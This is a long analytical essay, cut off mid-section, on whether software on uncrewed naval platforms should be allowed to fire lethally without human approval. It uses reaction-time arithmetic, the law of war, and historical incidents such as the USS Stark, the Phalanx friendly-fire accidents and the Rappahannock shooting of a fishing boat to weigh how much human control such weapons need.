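# The ethics of letting AI make split-second decisions to kill on patrol boats and other unmanned platforms

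## What is being delegated, and how much time there is

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The definition includes simple devices, such as a sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it, as well as a gun whose software uses artificial intelligence to tell one vessel from another and then fires. Navies have used a few such weapons for decades, chiefly to shoot down incoming missiles. They now also have crewless drone boats, steered remotely or by on-board software, and some of these carry weapons. The ethical dispute is over whether the software on such a boat should be allowed to fire at something it has classed as hostile without waiting for a person, and who is responsible for the deaths if the software was wrong.

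Suppose a drone boat is patrolling at night off a busy coast, near an anchored supply ship. Its radar shows an unknown craft 1 km away, heading straight for it at 40 knots. The craft has no lights and does not answer the radio. It may be full of explosives, but it may also belong to smugglers trying to avoid the navy, or to a fishing crew with a broken radio who have not seen the low grey boat in the dark.

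### From detection to firing

Military writers call the sequence that ends in a strike a "kill chain". Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, describes the version for long-range missiles, in which forces locate the target, pass its position to the weapon, launch, and strike. A patrol boat carries both the sensors and the gun, so it helps to divide the sequence into smaller steps. The radar or camera detects an object. The software tracks it, combining successive detections into a course and speed, then classifies what it is, including whether it is hostile. A person or the software decides whether to fire. If the gun fires, the sensors assess the result, which determines whether the gun fires again.

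The degree of human control can differ at each of these steps. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is running. In his 2015 *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advised diplomats to ask which of these applies to each task. A homing missile, for example, steers itself, but a person has launched it at a particular target. On the drone boat, detection and tracking could run with nobody checking each echo, an operator ashore could watch the classifications and overrule them, and the gun could still require a person's approval to fire. People argue about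 the decision to shoot at a particular craft at a particular moment.

The steps are less separate than they appear in the list. An operator who sees a red symbol marked "hostile" and presses "approve" is in the loop at the decision step, but by then the software has largely made the decision. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that "human in the loop" generally conveys only a degree of direct human involvement, which leaves open how much the person understands.

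"On the loop" is looser still. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats the line between on and out of the loop as a difference of degree, since a sentry gun selects and engages targets by itself until a commander switches it off. The entry puts the US Navy's Phalanx ship-defence gun out of the loop because people monitor and react so much worse than the machine does. Scharre counts defensive systems of this general type as supervised because an operator can intervene. Both descriptions seem fair, and which one fits depends on whether a person has enough time to notice a mistake and stop it. Scharre also notes that operators of today's defensive systems have physical access to them and can disable a weapon that doesn't respond to software commands. An uncrewed boat lacks this safeguard because nobody is aboard to disable the weapon.

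Civilian shipping offers some evidence on how well people supervise boats from a distance. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on software for autonomous vessels, cites a controlled study in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels. The number of seconds they had also materially affected whether they took over successfully. According to the paper, there was no known published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. The study did not involve combat, where operators would probably do worse.

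### The time available

The arithmetic is distance divided by speed. One knot is 0.514 metres per second, and Mach 1 at sea level is roughly 340.

| What is approaching | Speed | Distance when first seen | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at 60 knots | 30.9 m/s | 1 km | 32 seconds |
| Boat at 40 knots | 20.6 m/s | 1 km | 49 seconds |
| Boat at 40 knots | 20.6 m/s | 5 km | 4 minutes |
| Missile at Mach 2.5 | about 850 m/s | 25 km | about 30 seconds |
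| Missile at Mach 0.9 | about 306 m/s | 25 km | about 80 seconds |

If the drone boat must stop an explosive craft at least 200 metres away, it has 39 seconds against the 40-knot boat and 26 against the 60-knot one. That is little time, but an operator who is already watching can look at a camera picture, call on the radio, order a warning shot and still refuse or approve the attack. An operator who is watching four other boats, or who has to be fetched, does not have time to do this. These times assume a starting distance of 1 km. If the radar tracks the craft from 5 km out, the operator has minutes, and the 49 seconds cover only the last kilometre.

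Missiles are different, because many anti-ship missiles skim the waves and stay hidden by the curve of the earth until they are close. Military Wiki's *Sea skimming* says they appear over the horizon about 28 to 46 km from the ship, which gives about 25 to 60 seconds of warning. Those distances and times are consistent only for supersonic missiles, since at Mach 0.9 even 28 km takes about 90 seconds. But the defending crew spends much of the warning confirming the track and firing longer-range weapons. "Split-second" is a fair description of the time left for a gun that can hit a missile only in the last 2 km of its flight. The gun must aim, fire, correct and fire again within six and a half seconds against the slower missile in the table, and in under two and a half against the faster one.

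Most encounters between boats leave more than a split second to decide. But a craft that idles among fishing boats 200 metres away and then turns to attack at 40 knots arrives in under ten seconds. The attacker creates that emergency by looking like everyone else, and reacting faster does not make software better at telling the attacker from the fishermen.

### Three reasons for delegating

Advocates of delegation most often cite a shortage of time, and for missile defence this reason is hard to dispute. Scharre said in 2015 that at least thirty countries already had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes, for attacks whose volume and speed would overwhelm human operators. Newer missiles leave defenders even less time. Kraska writes that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, force the defender to decide with minimal warning and imperfect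 information.

Scharre's phrase combines two separate problems, speed and volume. If ten boats converge on the supply ship from different directions, a single operator still has 39 seconds in total, but less than four seconds for each boat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists swarms of coordinated weapons among the incentives for handing over more control, and Kraska expects that China might use saturation attacks, which send more missiles than a fleet's defences can handle. More operators could give each boat more attention, but they would still have only 39 seconds. Whether a navy employs them depends partly on money.

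Another case is the lost radio link. The craft may be ten minutes away and the operator alert, but an enemy is jamming the signal, so no approval can arrive. Delegation goes furthest in this case because the operator cannot stop the boat either, which rules out "on the loop" supervision. This case also has the most alternatives to autonomous fire. Scharre pointed out that a person could approve targets over a link as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem, so a degraded connection can still be enough. A boat that has lost contact completely can hold its fire, turn away or go home. The loss of the link supports autonomous fire only where retreat would abandon something the boat is there to protect, or where a navy wants the boat to keep hunting alone.

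Arguments for autonomy tend to cite the need for speed and the loss of communications together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI, mentions that a military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper urging Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, grants that autonomy is valuable for both purposes but holds that the same benefits carry great risk. It helps to ask whether a proposal is meant to address a lack of time or a lack of communications. A boat's need for autonomous fire against missiles does not by itself justify autonomous fire against a speedboat.

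The time available also depends on the choices militaries make. Scharre named a further motive for building autonomous weapons, the fear that rivals will build them, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how the pressure to match an opponent's speed gradually erodes human decision-making. If both sides' boats can fire in two seconds, a navy that waits thirty seconds for its operator is at a disadvantage that neither side had before.

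### The duties that apply in war

The law of war imposes duties whether a person or a machine fires, and most of the ethical argument also assumes them. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain expected. Precautions are all the feasible steps an attacker must take to check a target and spare civilians before attacking. *Law at the Speed of AI* locates these duties in articles 51 and 57 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

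The rules on precautions and proportionality work a little differently at sea. Kraska, who teaches at the US Naval War College, reads the 1977 treaty as requiring only "reasonable" precautions in fights between ships, while attacks on land require all "feasible" ones, though he acknowledges that a well-known manual of naval law applies the stricter standard to both. His examples of reasonable precautions would suit the patrol boat. They are warning a suspicious vessel by radio or visual signal, boarding it before escalating, and aborting the attack if civilian small craft enter the area. The proportionality assessment at sea includes harm to a fishing boat beside the target but not to civilians aboard an enemy warship, because naval law treats the ship, not the people in it, as the target. A hostile speedboat with three people aboard is therefore treated as an object, although firing at it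 will probably kill all three.

An autonomous weapon changes when somebody can carry out these duties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the weapon does not decide anything in the legal sense. In its view, the attack begins when a person switches the weapon on, and that person must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The person therefore has to make the judgement some hours before a craft appears on the screen, with plenty of time but no craft to look at, instead of in the last thirty seconds before a strike.

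How bad that trade is depends on the target. An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one hours later. A civilian speedboat becomes a military objective only through its use or intended use, and the ICRC considers the signs of such use too varied and context-dependent for the generalized target profiles on which autonomous weapons rely. The unknown craft in the example, if it is an attacker, may well be such a boat. The ICRC also rejects speed as an excuse. If a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would have let a person prevent civilian harm, the duty of precautions may require the slower one.

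### War and peacetime patrol

All of this concerns armed conflict, but most patrols take place outside it, under different rules. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, issued jointly by the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022), covers both situations. In war, forces may attack enemy combatants at any time, unless those combatants have surrendered or are out of the fight because they are wounded, shipwrecked or captured. Forces may attack an identified enemy warship even if it is not doing anything threatening.

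In peacetime, a commander may use force in self-defence only against an attack under way (a hostile act) or the imminent threat of one (demonstrated hostile intent). Force must be necessary, meaning that no other effective means exists, and the unit should give a warning first if time and circumstances permit. Force must also be proportionate, which has a different meaning here: no more force than is needed to respond decisively to the threat.

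On a peacetime patrol, the software therefore has to judge what the people aboard a vessel are about to do, whereas in war it is often enough to identify the vessel. According to the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, commanders often find the intent of approaching small boats, jet skis and swimmers very difficult to establish, especially in crowded coastal waters. Commanders may announce a warning zone around their ships to help judge intent, but other vessels have no obligation to stay outside it, and nobody may fire on them merely for entering. That rules out the simplest program for the drone boat, which would fire at anything that crosses a line 500 metres away and keeps coming.

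A drone boat on patrol also has ordinary seafaring duties. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the United States claims the right to use such boats for any lawful purpose at sea, including surface warfare, and that this right carries the same responsibilities crewed ships have to keep a look-out, show due regard for others and help people in distress. If the drone boat fires on a craft that turns out to be a fishing boat, it has nobody aboard to pull survivors from the water.

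### The main positions

One view would permit autonomous fire wherever the software makes fewer errors than people do. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command already expected machines to meet that standard in 2005, in a remark quoted in *Warfare*: "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes." A more restrictive view would permit autonomous fire only in defence and only against materiel targets, meaning objects such as missiles, drones or vehicles. The ICRC comes close to this. It proposes banning autonomous weapons aimed at people and confining the others to objects that are military by nature, under human supervision and away from civilians. A third view would never permit autonomous fire. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), takes this view and proposes a "Principle of Human Control". *Beyond Killer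 Robots* (2026) describes opponents as objecting to handing a machine the judgement to kill at all, not only to the mistakes it might make.

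## Ship-defence guns that already fire by themselves

Navies already let some guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval. The best known is the Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radar and computer. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and fifteen other countries also use it. Kunstmann (2025) describes such guns as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times" in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a US Navy laboratory that tests them. Defending ships against missiles is probably the easiest use of autonomous fire to justify.

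### How the Phalanx picks a target

The Phalanx has two radar antennas. One searches the area and measures each object's bearing, distance, speed, heading and height. The gun's computer then applies three tests:

- The object must be getting closer. The computer discards anything moving away.
- The object must be able to hit the ship. If it is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its heading and speed whether it could still turn and do so.
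- The object's speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits.

If an object passes the computer's checks, the gun turns to face it. When the object is about 8 km away, a second, more precise antenna takes over the tracking. At about 2 km, the gun opens fire at up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet.

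None of these tests identifies the object. The Phalanx does not use the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, so its computer can tell a missile from a friendly jet only by how they move. A video in The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* shows a Phalanx turning to follow what looks like an airliner, then lowering its barrel. According to the article, there was no real danger because the gun fires by itself only in fully automatic mode.

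In manual mode, the gun does everything up to the shot, then recommends firing and waits for an operator to act. In automatic mode, the crew decides when to switch the mode on and off and where to set the speed limits. A missile at Mach 0.9 takes about 20 seconds to close from 8 km to 2 km, and one at Mach 2.5 takes about seven. A sailor who already suspects that the gun is following a friendly plane could stop it in 20 seconds, but seven seconds is very little time for someone who first has to work out what the gun is tracking.

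Many American warships also have Aegis, which links a powerful radar to the ship's missiles and can run the whole sequence from detection to launch without a person. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, explains that the crew programs Aegis before a deployment with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about where an object is, how it moves, whether it is in the air or on the water, and whether it gives a friendly reply. A simplified rule might be to engage any unidentified object that is low, inbound and faster than 500 knots. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

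When Montgomery wrote, the US Navy did not use Aegis this way. A person had to approve each engagement, and a keyed switch could disable the missile launchers. The operators she interviewed said this was because they thought the decision to kill belonged to the commanding officer and didn't trust the system to act alone. They distrusted it partly because they didn't understand how the rules interact once the crew has loaded them. They also knew that turbulent air or a nearby coast can make a radar show contacts that don't exist or miss ones that do.

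### USS Stark: the gun was on stand-by

On 17 May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was not a combatant. An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The Stark never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the evening minute by minute in his formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released with large parts blacked out.

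| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor operating the Phalanx leaves the control room for the toilet |
| 21:03 | The jet is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to send it a radio warning, and the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the Stark at 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile. A lookout sees a light on the horizon but at first takes it for something on the surface. The officer in charge now notices the turn |
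| 21:08 | The jet fires its second missile while the Stark is sending radio warnings |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The Phalanx stayed on stand-by throughout. A few days later, Captain Glenn Brindel said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck, but the investigation contradicts this.

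His worry about friendly aircraft was reasonable. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the United States treated Iraq as practically an ally. A Phalanx left in automatic mode for the whole patrol might have saved the Stark, but it might also have shot down an Iraqi pilot on another day.

It is also uncertain whether the gun would have worked. The U.S. Navy's investigators found a badly connected wire that had sometimes made it fail one of its tests. The crew had not fired it for calibration since March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. The missiles came in near the edge of the arc the gun could cover, but the U.S. Naval Institute thinks it might have stopped both if it had been in automatic mode and the ship had turned side-on. Sharp was more confident about the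 ship's defences as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that, "if properly employed", they could have protected the ship without it having to take the first hit.

The Stark's crew had four minutes between the jet's turn towards the ship and the first impact, and about two after the first launch, though the attack is often the first example given of what a navy risks by keeping a person in the loop. Three days earlier an Iraqi jet had approached another American warship, USS Coontz. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The jet never turned towards them. The Stark's crew wasted the time they had, and 37 sailors died mainly because of that inattention. An automatic gun would have been a backup. That is a good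 reason to have one, but it is a different reason from people being too slow, and a navy can also reduce inattention by training its watch officers better.

### USS Gravely: about five seconds

The destroyer USS Gravely provides better evidence about speed. On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US military's regional command, announced only that the Gravely had shot it down and that nobody was hurt. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* then reported, citing four officials, that the missile had come within a mile and that the ship had used its Phalanx, for the first time since American ships began intercepting Houthi missiles late in 2023. Destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more.

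*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second. At that speed, a missile one mile away arrives in just over five seconds, and one eight miles away arrives in about 42 seconds.

Nobody has explained publicly why the missile got so close. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a defence official declined to say why a ship with several longer-range weapons had needed its last-resort gun. A missile can evidently get past those weapons, leaving only the gun to stop it. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* mentions that three weeks earlier the British destroyer HMS Diamond had also used its guns while shooting down seven Houthi drones in one day.

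The Phalanx can also fire in manual mode, so the Gravely's escape does not prove that automatic fire saved it. But an operator with five seconds left could have approved the shot only if they were already watching the track and expecting the recommendation. Pressing the button would have added very little judgement to what the computer had already done.

### When the guns hit friends

The risk that worried Captain Brindel is real. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds hit the Missouri and one passed through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

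The department says that the gun "malfunctioned", without explaining how. It places the burst during an Iraqi missile attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later the same day, after another ship had seen smoke from a burning oil well and warned of a missile. If that is right, the gun fired during a false alarm. In both versions the gun made the targeting error. It may not have been broken, since chaff is designed to deceive radar and the gun had no other sensor. The crew was partly responsible because it left the gun in automatic mode with a friendly battleship close by. None of the three tests considers what is behind a target, and in The War Zone's version the chaff had fallen between the two ships.

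The same weakness led to an officer's death during an exercise in October 1989. The Phalanx aboard USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell, because its computer still classified the drone as a threat when it was no longer dangerous. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, which the people running the exercise had allowed into the line of fire.

Crew error was the main cause when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder on 4 June 1996. The aircraft was towing a target past the ship for gunnery practice, and the ship's Phalanx gun hit the plane instead. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri's boat picked them up. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that people first blamed a mechanical failure. But Japan's official inquiry, reported in The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in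 Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996), found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before contacting the plane to confirm its position. It also faulted the captain for failing to catch the mistake.

The two governments disagreed about the length of the cable, which affects how easy the mistake was to make. American officials said the target was 2.5 miles behind the plane, or more than twenty seconds of flight at 340 knots. A Japanese official said it was 100 metres, or about half a second. Either way, the gun could not correct the officer's error, because a tow plane and a towed target both look to it like approaching objects. Only the officer could check which was which, and he skipped that check.

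People also make mistakes of this kind when they decide on each shot themselves. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter in December 2024. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators traced the Gettysburg's error to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

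### The argument from reaction time

The argument for automatic fire in ship defence runs roughly as follows:

1. A crew may use force to stop a missile that is about to hit their ship, and their captain has a duty to protect them.
2. Some missiles get so close that a person cannot recognise the threat, decide and fire in time.
3. A gun in automatic mode can destroy some of those missiles.
4. No other precaution would protect the crew about as well.
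5. The harm to expect from the gun's mistakes is small beside the deaths it prevents.

Therefore the captain may let the gun fire at such missiles without anyone approving each shot.

The right of self-defence is hardly disputed here, and the claim about time is sound within the gun's own range. The useful firing time is even shorter than the time between opening fire and impact. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Academies, 2001) rates the Phalanx's effectiveness as low inside 500 metres, because the wreckage of a missile can still hit the ship. That leaves a useful range of 1.5 km, which a missile crosses in about five seconds at Mach 0.9 and under two at Mach 2.5. The gun's record is also more modest than its reputation. The same report credits it with successes against Exocet and Harpoon missiles in exercises but only limited capability against targets that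 manoeuvre, and the Gravely's interception adds one success in combat.

Other precautions may work as well as the gun, depending on the ship and the circumstances. A crew that is awake and has its longer-range missiles ready will seldom need the gun. But some incoming missiles will still get through, and switching on the gun then has little downside for the crew.

The accidents above killed one person and the attack on the Stark killed 37, but this comparison favours automatic fire less than it seems to. Captains such as Brindel kept the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft were about, so the low toll from accidents partly reflects their restraint. A navy that left the mode on all the time could not assume the same record.

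Montgomery thinks policy-makers who insist on human judgement rely on outdated assumptions about how much time crews have to decide. She opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission before firing because the ship is on a peacetime mission. Missiles approach at Mach 3, the alarm sounds less than five seconds before impact, and the ship launches its own missiles too late.

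The story is plausible, but a missile at Mach 3 that first appears 25 km away takes about 25 seconds to arrive. Most of the Nitze's warning time has therefore gone before the alarm, and detection may be partly at fault. She also reports that Aegis operators distrust the system partly because its radar can produce false contacts. A false contact is most dangerous on this kind of mission, where, as she says, an accidental shot could start a conflict with China. She concludes that the military should build systems its people have good reason to trust. That seems right, but having less time to decide does not make a system more trustworthy.

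### Deciding in advance

Another defence of the automatic mode is that the captain, not the machine, decides to fire. On this view, a captain who switches the mode on has decided that the gun should destroy whatever approaches within certain limits until someone switches it off. The captain has made the choice earlier than usual, and for a class of targets instead of one. The ICRC similarly holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, but it concludes that the person must first make a demanding list of checks.

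Brindel's explanation fits this account well, because he made a judgement about a class of targets. He realised that in automatic mode the gun would also fire at harmless aircraft, so he kept it in manual. The Navy also treated the state of the ship's defences as a human responsibility. Its investigators accused Brindel of "laxness", and he and his weapons officer left the service. Aegis doctrine statements are even closer to decisions made in advance, because the crew writes them down as rules.

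But deciding about a class is only as good as deciding about each case if the cases are alike in the ways that matter. One test is whether a captain who could pause before each shot and take a proper look would make the same decision. A captain would almost always fire at an incoming missile, so deciding in advance loses very little, but any captain would have held fire at the chaff in front of the Missouri. The Jarrett's captain had presumably meant to authorise fire at incoming missiles, but the system fired at anything its radar and computer classified as one. A crew that doesn't understand how its Aegis rules interact has the same problem, because it can't know which shots it has approved.

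Several conditions make such surprises rare in missile defence. An object flying low towards a warship at 300 metres a second is very probably attacking it, and few civilians fly that way at sea. The captain can switch the mode on when an attack seems likely and off again minutes or hours later. The ship also carries a crew whose lives depend on the gun. These conditions do not always hold, even for the Phalanx. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists high-speed aircraft as well as missiles among the gun's automatic targets, so the mode can kill a pilot. In 1987, friendly aircraft flew over the Persian Gulf daily.

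Most of the conditions fail when the target is a boat with people in it. Course and speed alone were not enough to identify the unknown craft in the earlier example, and at 40 knots it is about one-fifteenth as fast as a subsonic missile. If a crew lowered the minimum target speed enough to include it, ferries, pleasure craft and many helicopters would meet it too.

A drone boat also operates for longer. It may patrol for weeks, and a judgement about local traffic made at noon can be wrong by dusk, when the fishing fleet goes out. There are many civilians near a coast. A drone boat also has no crew to save, so if it kills three people to protect its own hull, it has traded lives for equipment. If it is guarding an anchored supply ship, people aboard that ship may die, but the drone boat then has about 39 seconds to respond instead of five.

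According to an archived U.S. Navy fact file, the Phalanx gun engages missiles and aircraft automatically, but the later version, which has an infrared camera, uses a "man-in-the-loop" system against small, fast surface craft. The reason may be partly technical, as the early radar worked poorly against targets on the water. But the camera also lets an operator see the target, and there is usually time to do so when the target is a boat.

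The argument for firing automatically at missiles would partly apply to a crewless boat packed with explosives, because nobody is aboard and it has no innocent reason to approach. But the software would first have to establish that the boat is empty, which none of the Phalanx's three tests can do.

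## USNS Rappahannock: a fishing boat taken for an attacker

On the afternoon of 16 July 2012 the USNS Rappahannock, a 31,000-tonne tanker that refuels American warships, was about ten miles off the port of Jebel Ali, near Dubai, when the Tharath, a small fishing boat on its way home from a day's trawling, turned towards it at speed. The tanker had a civilian crew, but the Navy had put an armed security team aboard. Little more than a minute after the boat turned, the team opened fire with a .50-calibre machine gun, killing A. Sekar, a 29-year-old Indian fisherman, and wounding three of the seven others in the boat.

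People made every decision that afternoon, but they had roughly the same evidence and time that a drone boat's software would have.

### What happened in the last thousand metres

The Pentagon published a timeline the next day, which Miklaszewski (2012) reproduced in *Pentagon* for NBC News. Lookouts sighted the boat at 14:50, five miles off the starboard side and making 20 to 25 knots. At 14:51 it was 1,200 yards away and turned directly towards the ship. The team began its warnings, and the boat was still approaching when it was 900 yards away. The team fired at 14:52, as the boat neared 100 yards. The boat then slowed for the first time, went round the stern and stopped.

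The first entry cannot be right. A boat at 25 knots needs at least nine minutes to get from five miles away to 1,200 yards, and the timeline has only about one minute between the two. Either the lookouts saw the boat well before 14:50 or it was much closer than five miles. The rest of the timeline is consistent. At 25 knots the boat would have taken 78 seconds to get from its turn to the point where the team fired, about seven seconds from the hull.

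The Navy's investigation, released in 2013, put the boat's speed higher, at over 28 knots, and estimated that the boat came within 75 feet. The Pentagon's timeline had mentioned warnings by radio and flashing lights, but the investigators found that the team had used a laser device and fired warning shots with tracer bullets, which glow in flight, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013). The boat could not have received a radio call because it carried no communications gear, according to the US military's description in Newsday's *Fisherman*. Lights and lasers are also harder to notice in the middle of a July afternoon.

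The survivors said they had no warning. One of them, Muthu Muniraj, told Badam in *Double probe into US Navy sea shooting* that the crew had slowed down to let the ship pass and came under fire after crossing behind it. But he told Reuters, in an interview that NDTV carried, that "we were speeding up to try and go around them". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the boat could have slowed down and then sped up. In both, the crew was trying to keep out of the ship's way.

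Both sides may have been honest. A boat steering to pass close behind a moving ship may point straight at it for several seconds, and the team may have given warnings that nobody on the boat noticed over the noise of its three outboard motors. Dubai's police chief thought the boat had been on its proper course and called the shooting a "clear misjudgment". The Emirati authorities took no part in the Navy's inquiry, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two accounts.

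The Navy cleared the team. According to the findings quoted in The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*, the boat's speed, its apparent collision course and its failure to respond to two warnings led the sailors to "a reasonable assessment" that it was an imminent threat. The gunner fired moments before the order came, which the investigators accepted as self-defence. The Navy paid Sekar's family 500,000 rupees, then about $9,200.

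### USS Cole and the opposite mistake

The sailors' fear dated from 12 October 2000, when a small boat full of explosives blew a hole in the side of the destroyer USS Cole as it refuelled in the harbour of Aden, Yemen. *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole*, a report for Congress (Perl and O'Rourke, 2001), gives the toll as 17 dead and 39 wounded. Rear Admiral Terry McKnight, who later commanded a counter-piracy force in the same waters, writes in The National's *After the USS Cole, a new naval reality in Gulf encounters* that the attackers waved to the ship's watch moments before the explosion.

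The Cole's sentries could hardly have stopped the attackers. Crew members told The Washington Post (*Sentries on Cole could not have fired*) that the guards had unloaded guns and needed an officer's permission to shoot unless someone shot at them first. After the blast, Petty Officer John Washak aimed a machine gun at a second small boat, and a senior chief ordered him to turn the gun away. No second attack came, so the chief was right about that boat, although he could not have known it. "It's like we're trained to hesitate now," Washak said. A shipmate thought the crew would have been in more trouble for shooting two foreigners than for losing 17 sailors.

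The official reviews of the attack on the USS Cole mostly did not conclude that crews should shoot sooner. The USS Cole Commission (2001) judged the standing rules on the use of force adequate and advised no change. Navy investigators reviewed the ship's security plan and concluded that the crew had skipped at least 11 protective measures that might have prevented the attack or reduced the casualties. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001) lists identifying approaching small craft among them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cole Probe Raises Security Questions*, the crew had apparently not inspected the harbour work boats that handled the ship's mooring lines and took away its garbage. If the crew had known which boats belonged in the harbour, it would have had a reason to challenge the attackers' boat.

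Still, crews had also learned that an approaching boat could be an attacker. In 2004 an exploding dhow killed three men from another American vessel, USS Firebolt, and the Navy said that both attacks had shaped its rules. *U.S. Navy to Deal With Fishermen Shooting Fallout* (Schuler, 2012) reports that earlier in July 2012, US naval intelligence had warned ships in nearby waters about possible attacks by extremists. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *USNS Rappahannock* (2012), a commentary from the day after the shooting, argued that doing nothing would have been "almost unforgivable", though it regretted the deaths and injuries.

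The bombers waved as they arrived in a harbour full of work boats, while the fishermen approached at 25 knots or more on what looked like a collision course. A system that fired based on speed and heading would have shot the fishermen and might well have let the bombers through.

### What a warning tells the defender

Naval crews normally give a series of warnings before they shoot at anyone. They call on the radio, then use lights, the horn or a loud-hailer, then flares or a laser, then warning shots. Next they fire to disable the boat, and finally to destroy it. The order varies, and crews skip steps when they are short of time.

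Each warning is both a message to the other crew and a test of their intentions. The test is good only if harmless crews usually react and attackers usually don't. Radio is a poor test. A reply may identify the boat, but silence means little because many small fishing boats have no radio, have it tuned to another channel, or have a skipper who doesn't speak English. Lights and horns reach boats without radios, but the people aboard have to notice the signal and realise that it is for them. A loud-hailer needs a short distance and a common language. Warning shots are the hardest to ignore. If a crew sees bullets hitting the water ahead and keeps coming, there are fewer innocent explanations, though the throttle may have jammed or the helmsman may have thrown himself flat on the deck.

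An attacker can also pass these tests. He can answer the radio politely, or wave.

A boat that ignores repeated warnings may still not intend to attack. In 2021 armed speedboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard came within 68 yards of USS Firebolt and a Coast Guard cutter. The U.S. Navy said they kept manoeuvring at close range despite repeated warnings by radio and loud-hailer, and moved away only after the Firebolt fired warning shots. Another Iranian boat approached USS Tempest head-on to within 200 yards, ignoring radio calls and flares, and the Associated Press reported that it turned away after three warning shots from the Tempest's companion. None of the boats attacked. The speedboats came closer than the Tharath had when the Rappahannock's team opened fire. The American crews presumably knew whom they were facing and guessed that this was harassment. They would have started a battle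 with Iran if they had followed a rule that treated silence and closeness as hostile intent.

Every step also takes time. The Tharath went from 900 yards away to 100 in 57 seconds. If a crew takes 15 seconds to notice a signal, understand it and turn, there is time for fewer than four steps. Software could start warning a boat as soon as the boat turned, using lights, sirens and recorded messages in Tamil, Hindi, Urdu and Arabic, without first looking up a procedure. A navy could automate these warnings and still leave the decision to fire to a person.

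### What sensors can measure

Software can use a boat's range, course and speed to predict the closest point of approach, which is how near the boat will pass if neither vessel changes course. It does this faster and more consistently than a lookout with binoculars.

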